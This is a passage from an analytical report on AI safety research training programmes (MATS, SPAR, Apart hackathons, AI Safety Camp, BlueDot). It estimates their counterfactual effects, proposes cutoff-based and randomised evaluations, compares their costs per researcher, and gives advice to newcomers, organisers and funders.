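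Clay also gives a preliminary estimate that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, close to MATS's own figure. He acknowledges that he produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide who counted. His data include people who were still on a fellowship at the time and cover about half of the fellows that Apart and MATS each reported in late 2025. If people who left the field were harder to find, the 80% estimate is too high.

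### What would have happened anyway

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. BlueDot and Arb Research have both tried to estimate this by judging each case.

| | Traced | New to the field since the programme | Judged to have changed course because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 | 105 (31%) | About 20 (6%) |
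| AI Safety Camp, 4th to 6th editions | 101 | 21 (21%) | 8 (8%) |

Of the 105 people who had started working in AI safety since joining BlueDot's course, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot thinks most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course.

Arb Research traced the careers of 101 participants and counted those who had published nothing on AI safety before the camp but did afterwards. It excluded the camp project and any follow-up to it, which makes this test stricter than most. Twenty-one people passed, and eight of them had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. Arb Research estimated with 70% confidence that the camp turns 5–10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. In its survey, four of 24 people (17%) called the camp pivotal.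 Even if no other participant felt the same, that would be 1.6% of all 249.

The two results are close, and both are several times smaller than the raw figures, but the agreement may be a coincidence. BlueDot excluded people because of their plans and Arb Research because of their experience, and neither rule is reliable. Many people plan to enter a field and never do, so some of BlueDot's 85 may have entered it because of the course. Some of the 20 may have changed their minds because of the heavy news coverage of AI in 2023. Arb Research's eight come from camps held before project leads took over from established mentors, so they are also weak evidence about the camp in its present form.

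A yes-or-no judgement also leaves out the benefit to people who would have entered the field anyway but started sooner because of the programme. BlueDot believes it sped up the careers of the other 85, and one AI Safety Camp alumnus guesses that without the camp he would have started working in the field at least a year later. If BlueDot's 20 people each stayed for five years, and the other 85 each started one year earlier than they would have, the course would have added 100 years of work through the 20 and 85 through the rest. With these invented durations, leaving out the earlier starts would miss almost half of the effect.

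Another difficulty is that a participant who gets a research job may only displace another candidate. If an interpretability team has money for one researcher and several good candidates, a programme that prepares one of them changes who does the work and perhaps how well, but not how many people do it. Even a perfect study of individual participants would not show whether the programme had increased the total number of researchers. Arb Research makes a similar point when it notes that more researchers won't help if funding is what the field lacks.

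Kidd, MATS's co-director, thinks full-time residencies should be compared with what junior researchers would do without them, which he says is to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He also says that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers. If he is right, those applicants are the group to follow for comparison.

### A test at the admission line

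*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024), an economics paper, handles the same problem by comparing people whose test scores were just high enough to get into one of the 35 public universities in Texas with people whose scores fell just short. People one point above and one point below a cut-off are much alike, so later differences between the groups should come from admission. Students just above the cut-off were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those just below it, and eventually earned about 8% more.

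No AI safety programme has published such a comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Clay publicly asked for help finding out how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship. As far as the essay's author knows, nobody has taken up the request. There also seems to be no controlled study of whether a short research project makes a newcomer more likely to stay in research.

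MATS has most of the data it would need to compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff. The comparison should be between the last applicants offered a place and the first ones not offered one, a cutoff that each mentor or group of mentors sets separately. The evaluator should therefore take the one or two applicants on either side of each cutoff and pool these small groups. The cutoff for reaching the final stage would not work. For summer 2026, MATS scored its applicants with the help of a language model, and about 600 of some 2,200 advanced to that stage. Hardly anyone near the bottom of the 600 got an offer, so comparing the applicants ranked 590th and 610th would be useless.

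The comparison also needs to combine several cohorts. Suppose that 70% of those just above the admission cutoff become continuing researchers, and 55% of those just below. With 60 people on each side, the margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 17 points, so the programme might have had no effect. With 240 on each side, the margin is about 9 points. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could collect that many people in about a year and a half and check on them two years later. Including more people from each cohort would be faster, but the two groups would be less alike because they would include people further from the cutoff.

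Some of the people who just missed will get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Moving these people into the admitted group would spoil the comparison, since those who try again are probably the more determined ones. They should stay where they were, and the evaluator can correct for them:

effect of taking part = difference in outcomes / difference in participation

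Suppose that 95% of the people just above the line take part and 15% of those just below get into a later cohort. If 66% of the upper group and 54% of the lower group become continuing researchers, the effect of taking part is (66 − 54) / (95 − 15) = 12 / 80 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Many of those who missed the line will join SPAR or another programme instead. That needs no correction if the aim is to measure what MATS adds to the options people already have, which a funder of MATS would want to know.

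SPAR could run an even cleaner test by choosing some participants at random. Each mentor could name two applicants who seem equally suitable for the last place on the team, and SPAR could toss a coin to choose between them. With 137 projects, as in spring 2026, that would give 137 pairs. If 20% of the winners and 10% of the losers became continuing researchers, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 percentage points after one round and 6 after two. Mentors would give up almost nothing, since they would already have said that the two seem equally suitable. SPAR would have to ask applicants on the application form for permission to look them up later. A comment on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggests following the participants of SPAR, MATS and similar programmes over time, but without random selection, differences between the programmes would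 mostly reflect who gets into each.

Organisers can compare applicants on either side of an admission cutoff only if a hackathon turns people away, as Bogotá did with about 120 of its 179 applicants in 2026. But if a hackathon turns even 2% of participants into researchers, an organiser would need thousands of people on each side of the cutoff to detect the effect. Testing the effect of the invitation to continue after a hackathon is more realistic. Although the groups are smaller, the effect should be much larger.

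All of these designs measure the effect on people close to the admission cutoff. The strongest applicants might gain less from a programme, because they would have found a mentor anyway, or more, because they can make better use of one. The effect near the cutoff is what a funder needs when deciding whether to pay for ten extra places, but deciding whether to close the programme requires the average effect across all participants, which none of these designs measures.

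### Who stays in interpretability

Hardly any programme reports how many people stay in interpretability itself. MATS wrote in 2024 that an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni continuing in research, but it gave no number. BlueDot, Apart and AI Safety Camp report figures for AI safety as a whole. Clay's data include which fellowship people attended but not what they now study.

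An employer's name doesn't reliably show whether a former participant does interpretability research. Apollo Research has had an interpretability team, but it also tests models for deception, and a person hired there could do either. Fabien Roger, one of the eight people whom Arb Research thinks the camp redirected, went to Redwood Research, which is better known for its work on AI control. A programme could ask its alumni how much of their research in the past three months involved examining a model's internal workings.

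Nanda and his team have moved away from fully reverse engineering models towards whatever method solves a practical problem, and a former hackathon participant who does the same may be showing good judgement. A general AI safety funder would still count that person as a success, but one who pays only for interpretability might not. Apart's placement rate is about 2% of the people who submit a report, so the 70 or so who submitted one in November 2022 would be expected to produce one or two placements across all branches of AI safety. With so few, the organiser of a single event would do better to say what each person placed is doing now than to publish a percentage.

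## What each format costs and how to choose

A programme that turns 2% of its participants into researchers can be a better use of money than one that turns 60% into researchers, if it is cheap enough. Hackathons are cheap. MATS needs slightly more money for one extra fellow than Apart says it needs for three hackathons of 300 people each. But the two organisations leave different costs out of their published prices, so the prices need adjusting before they can be compared.

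### The published prices

| Programme | Date of figure | Published cost | Per person | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart hackathon, 300 people | November 2025 | $12,500 | $42 | Partners' computing credits |
| Apart Studio | November 2025 | $1,000 a place | $1,000 | Partners' computing credits |
| Apart Fellowship | November 2025 | $5,000 a place | $5,000 | Partners' computing credits |
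| Bogotá hub, 33 people | June 2026 | $3,430 | $104 | Organiser's time; central prizes, judging and platform |
| AI Safety Camp, 25 projects | 2025, for the 11th edition | $40,000 | About $490, counting $21,000 of savings | Stipends |
| SPAR | | None found | | |
| MATS, one extra fellow | Late 2025 | $40,800 | $40,800 | Probably most staff pay and the extension |

According to Apart Research, its partners give each hackathon team $400 of computing and each fellow more than $5,000, and a fellow uses at least $10,000 of resources in total.

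The price of a hackathon seems to have fallen. Open Philanthropy gave Apart Research $130,050 for four hackathons in 2022, or about $32,500 each, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)*. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, Apart offered donors three hackathons for $50,000, or about $16,700 each, and by November the price was $12,500. Apart may have counted different costs each time, so the real fall could be smaller.

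The Bogotá hub spent $1,594 on food, nearly half its spending, and $528 on a rented house. Total spending was $310 for each of the 11 reports, or $104 per person. The organiser worked unpaid in the evenings for six weeks. At 15 hours a week and $20 an hour, both invented figures, that time would add $1,800 and raise the cost per person to $158.

AI Safety Camp asked for $40,000 to run 25 projects and planned to add at least $21,000 left over from earlier camps. The combined $61,000 would pay two organisers $30,500 each. It works out to $2,440 per project, or about $490 per person with five people on each project, which was roughly the average in the 9th edition. For $70,000, the camp would hire a third organiser and run 35 projects. For $300,000, it would run 40 projects and offer stipends of $1,500 to leads and $1,000 to team members who needed them.

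These low prices depend on how much pay the organisers will accept. In 2024 they had budgeted $7,000 a month each, so $30,500 would pay one organiser for less than four and a half months. AI Safety Camp estimated basic costs of up to $126,000 for its 12th edition, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

### Estimating the full cost of MATS and SPAR

When raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS offers each summer 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. That leaves $13,800, or $1,150 a week over 12 weeks, for housing, meals, travel and everything else. Housing and food in Berkeley or London would take most of that, so the $40,800 can hardly include much staff pay or a six-month extension.

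MATS does not appear to have published the full cost of a place. Around the end of 2023, it put the cost at about $35,000 without staff time. It then funded 8.5 extra places for that winter's cohort at $22,400 each, and expected to pay $24,400 for each extra place the following summer. It had eight full-time staff and ran two cohorts a year of about 60 fellows each. If each staff member cost $150,000 a year, staff would have added $10,000 per fellow.

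The full cost per fellow in 2026 would be roughly $75,000, nearly twice the published price of $40,800. This estimate adds the same $10,000 for staff and an average of about $24,000 for the extension, assuming three quarters of fellows stay for another 26 weeks at the same weekly stipend. Larger cohorts may have reduced the staff cost per fellow, but office space and computing during the extension would raise the total.

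SPAR's costs are harder to work out. The only grant to it with a publicly recorded amount is $13,300 from Open Philanthropy in August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research — Research Mentorship Program*. Kairos (2026) has since announced $50 million over two years for all its programmes, including SPAR, from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. If SPAR received a tenth of that and took 500 mentees twice a year, it would have $2,500 per mentee. Kairos had kept SPAR's cost per participant low, but now intends to spend more on computing and staff.

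That figure leaves out the mentors' time. An older version of SPAR's website described SPAR as a volunteer programme. A mentor who gives four mentees a total of six hours a week for 13 weeks spends about 20 hours on each. Arb Research put base salaries for technical staff at private AI organisations at $200,000 to $300,000, or at least $100 an hour. At that rate, each mentee receives about $2,000 of donated time, close to the guess for SPAR's cash spending.

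### Why an extra place costs less than an average one

The marginal cost is what an organisation must spend to add one more participant. The full cost per participant is everything it spends, including salaries and rent, divided by the number of participants. The two can differ widely, as Apart's 2025 appeal shows. Apart asked for $954,800 to cover 12 months, of which about 73% was pay for eight staff, 16% was programme costs and travel, and 11% was overheads such as software, office rent and accounting.

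Apart expected more than 200 hackathon participants a month, or about 2,400 a year. Dividing its whole budget among them gives nearly $400 each, but in the same appeal Apart told donors that $200 would pay for three participants, or about $67 each. Both figures are defensible. Most of the staff's time goes to the Studio and the Fellowship, so it is unfair to charge all of it to hackathon participants. But the hackathons couldn't run for long if donors paid only $67 per participant and nobody paid for the office.

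The cost per paper shows the same gap. Apart said $100,000 would produce four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. It hoped to publish 10 to 15 papers in the year, and dividing its total budget by that number gives between $64,000 and $95,000 each.

Adding people to an event that is already running costs very little. Apart says its hackathons could take two or three times as many participants with minimal extra spending. But growth can raise the cost per project when it requires more staff. AI Safety Camp's first 25 projects would have cost $2,440 each and the next ten $3,000 each, because the organisers could not handle more than 25 without hiring somebody. Apart would also have to hire if larger hackathons sent more good teams to the Studio, and it estimated that another project manager would cost about $90,000 a year.

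### What one more researcher costs

A funder mainly wants to know what it costs to gain a researcher the field would not otherwise have had:

cost per additional researcher = total cost / (continuing researchers × share who needed the programme)

At Apart's prices, a hackathon with 300 participants, of whom ten enter the Studio and four the Fellowship, would cost $42,500 ($12,500 for the hackathon, $10,000 for the Studio and $20,000 for the Fellowship). A residency for ten MATS fellows, at $40,800 each, would cost $408,000. One of the four Apart fellows and six of the ten MATS fellows might become continuing researchers, though these numbers are guesses guided by the programmes' own placement figures.

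| Share who needed the programme | Hackathon route | Residency |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $42,500 | $68,000 |
| 50% | $85,000 | $136,000 |
| 25% | $170,000 | $272,000 |
| 10% | $425,000 | $680,000 |

The share of researchers who needed the programme matters far more than the choice of format. If half of the residency's researchers needed it, the hackathon route is cheaper only if at least 31% of its researchers needed the hackathon. Nobody has measured either share well enough to tell which route is cheaper.

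At a full cost of $75,000 per fellow, the residency's cost rises to $125,000 per continuing researcher before any counterfactual adjustment. Apart reported 26 placements in its first two and a half years, or about ten a year, so its full budget comes to roughly $92,000 per placement. This estimate is unfavourable to Apart because a larger budget should produce more placements and part of the money pays for research. But some of those placements may not be research jobs, which would make the cost per research job higher.

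The two routes also overlap. Apart Research lists MATS among the programmes its alumni have joined, but gives no numbers. If half of the researchers from the hackathon route also take a MATS place, the average cost rises by $20,400, to $62,900, and most of the hackathon route's price advantage disappears. Results would also vary widely from event to event. If each of the four fellows has a one in four chance of continuing, nearly a third of such events would produce no researchers.

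Arb Research did a similar calculation for AI Safety Camp. It combined its conversion estimate of 5–10%, which comes from camps with established mentors, with 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. This gave a cost per new researcher of $6,000 to $60,000, with $12,000 to $30,000 as the main estimate. Arb Research disclosed that its directors were alumni of the camp.

For comparison, Arb Research estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting an existing researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Training a new researcher for $30,000 looks like good value if a company or government then pays their salary. If the same funder pays it, training and two years of research cost $190,000, and the researcher's project must be better than whatever else that money could fund.

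### Cheap trials or concentrated support

Funders have disagreed about whether to back cheap programmes that many people can try. AI Safety Camp has asked the public to fund three editions in a row, most recently the 12th. In January 2024, it had €5,000 from a private donor and $7,000 in pledges, and the pledges would lapse unless it raised another $21,000. The camp survived that appeal. With 41 days left in the latest one on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, nobody had pledged anything there, although donors could also give directly and have their gifts matched.

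The camp's supporters say that it reaches people whom selective programmes miss and that it is cheap. One former participant thought it had less impact than MATS but was clearly worth continuing because it was about 50 times cheaper. On the figures above, an extra MATS place costs about 80 times as much as an average place at the camp.

An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund gave the most specific reply. He judged the 2023 camp by its project leads and their plans, and was keen on only a small fraction of them. He considered funding only those teams, but recommended against a grant because there were so few. He thought the leads were markedly weaker than in earlier years, when the fund had supported the camp, rightly in his view.

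Another critic argued that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so funders should care about the value of the research, not the number of new researchers. If that is right, giving the strongest entrants more time with good mentors could be worth more than training several average ones. But this requires identifying the strongest entrants early. Selection committees do this fairly well for people who have already published, but probably much less well for engineers who have never tried research, so cheap trials are most useful for that second group.

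Some donors objected more to the range of the camp's work than to its price. A commenter on the 11th edition's appeal suggested letting funders pay for technical research without also paying for campaigns. The organisers replied that they spend more than half their time on communication and logistics for everyone, and that earmarked stipends would be a burden to administer. They also feared that separate funds would set participants against one another. These are real drawbacks, but the camp probably loses some donors who want to fund only the research or only the campaigns.

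Apart's funding shortage in 2025 was different. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a past donor asked why an organisation seeking almost $1 million in 21 days had no reserve, and whether it had hired too fast. The appeal had by then raised $346 on Manifund. Apart replied by blaming a rejection from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose support it had confidently expected. It said that the fund's assessor had rated its application second highest, but that the fund was itself short of money.

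Apart conceded that it had planned its growth assuming funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and that staying at its mid-2024 size might have been wiser. It also said that restricted grants for particular research projects were fairly easy to get, while money for bringing in new people came mostly from three funders. So the refusal is good evidence that this kind of organisation needs a financial reserve, though only weak evidence about the quality of Apart's work. Apart carried on with about four full-time staff, and by November 2025 it was running a hackathon with over 1,000 participants.

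The case for cheap trials seems stronger when the sum is small. The whole 25-project camp would have cost as much as funding one and a half more MATS fellows, and giving about 125 people a try at research seems worth at least that much. The case is weaker for large sums, because open programmes soon run out of people to read the reports and follow up with the best participants, and a funder with $5 million would have to pay for mentors and managers anyway. Part of Kairos's grant went to SPAR, a mixed programme that is cheap per person but has experienced mentors and now turns away most applicants.

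### Advice for a newcomer

A weekend is enough for someone who only wants to find out whether they like interpretability. A hackathon provides a deadline and other people to work with, and the same project can be done alone for free. An AI Safety Camp place takes about 130 unpaid hours, which is a lot for this purpose.

Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, last updated in September 2025, recommends that people who want to continue after learning the basics spend two to four weeks in total on throwaway projects, with at least an hour after each to work out what went wrong. They should then work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop the project after each sprint by default unless it looks truly promising. Dropping a project is harder in a three-month team programme, so it is better to try a few small projects before committing to a programme.

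The next goal is to publish some research. Nanda calls public research output the best credential for finding a job, a PhD or a mentor, and thinks people overestimate how good a result must be to become a workshop paper. He also thinks well of people who publish carefully analysed negative results. AI Safety Camp and SPAR can lead to a first paper. The camp suits people who have found a project they like and don't mind a less experienced lead. Apart's Studio suits people who already have a good hackathon report and can direct their own work.

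A reference has to come from someone who has watched the applicant do research and whose judgement other researchers trust. SPAR is usually the best choice for this, but the mentor matters more than the programme. Nanda considers other mentoring programmes generally weaker than MATS, though often worth applying to if the mentor is good. An applicant should ask how often the mentor will meet them and whether earlier mentees finished anything.

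MATS gives similar advice to applicants, of whom it accepts about 4–7%. It looks for evidence of research ability, credible references, and a real commitment to reducing the risks from AI. It suggests joining SPAR or PIBBSS (a fellowship in AI safety research), working on self-directed projects, and publishing the results. For technical skills, it recommends courses such as ARENA and ML4Good, and coding practice for those applying to mentors who set a programming test. Clay counted the MATS alumni who had done another fellowship first, but there seems to be no published count of those who had done a hackathon.

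Applicants can keep their jobs until they have an offer. Someone earning $120,000 a year gives up about $27,700 during 12 weeks at MATS and receives $15,000, plus housing and meals, so the short-term loss is modest if their employer will hold the job open. Kairos has noticed more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to enter AI safety, but acceptance rates are so low that resigning before getting an offer is unwise for anyone without savings. MATS lists organisations that offer free careers advice and several funders that support independent research or training, including Coefficient Giving and Manifund.

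### Advice for an organiser

The right format depends mostly on which resources the organiser lacks. A local group with $3,500 and a volunteer can run a hub for an existing hackathon, because the central organiser supplies the prizes and judging. Two paid organisers without access to senior researchers can run something like AI Safety Camp if they have time to improve the project plans. A SPAR-style programme needs mentors before it needs much money. Copying MATS makes little sense without several hundred thousand dollars and mentors strong applicants would move cities to work with.

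Whichever format they choose, organisers should budget for follow-up in the months afterwards. In Bogotá, the limit on this was the organiser's spare time, not talent or money. Sixty paid hours at $25 an hour would have cost $1,500, less than the food. That would pay for fortnightly calls with the best three or four teams over a few months, which is probably worth more than a second hackathon.

An organiser should also settle next year's funding before hiring. A reserve of $238,700 would have covered three months of Apart's planned work and given it time to look for other donors. Depending on one fund is especially risky now because the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund, according to a notice shown with *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. AI Safety Camp argues that restarting a programme costs more than keeping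 it alive. This is plausible when two people hold most of the knowledge, so a smaller edition is usually better than a year off.

### Advice for a funder

A funder should ask each programme for its total spending, the number of people it accepted, and what another $10,000 or $100,000 would change. An unusually low cost per participant often means somebody is working for free, and the programme can end when that person finds a job. Paying an overworked organiser properly may do more good than paying for more places.

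For a funder who cares only about interpretability, the best use of a small sum is probably an Apart hackathon, which costs about $12,500 and could have a theme that requires work on the internals of models. Only three of the 27 projects in AI Safety Camp's 11th edition were about interpretability, so the funder would in effect pay about $22,000 for each one, nine times the average price of a project. SPAR has the same problem, since only about one in seven of its projects is about interpretability.

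A funder with $50,000 to $150,000 could keep the camp going for a year or help Apart take on more of its best hackathon teams. Spreading the same total over two years would save the organisers from writing another emergency appeal. A funder with much more than that would do better to pay for residency places and research managers, because they give people who have already passed a cheap trial enough time to finish a project.

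Funders also need to decide whether the field is short of researchers. In April 2026, Kairos argued that the biggest shortage was now of generalists who can start and run projects, and it has moved some of its effort towards them. One commenter on its funding announcement worried that some of the people it trains will go on to make AI more capable. A university organiser replied that safety research is so much smaller than capabilities research that training one person for each would still help. The commenter was not persuaded, because better safety work may itself let AI companies move faster. Interpretability researchers can easily find work at those companies, so a funder who shares this worry should ask where a programme's alumni work and what they do there.
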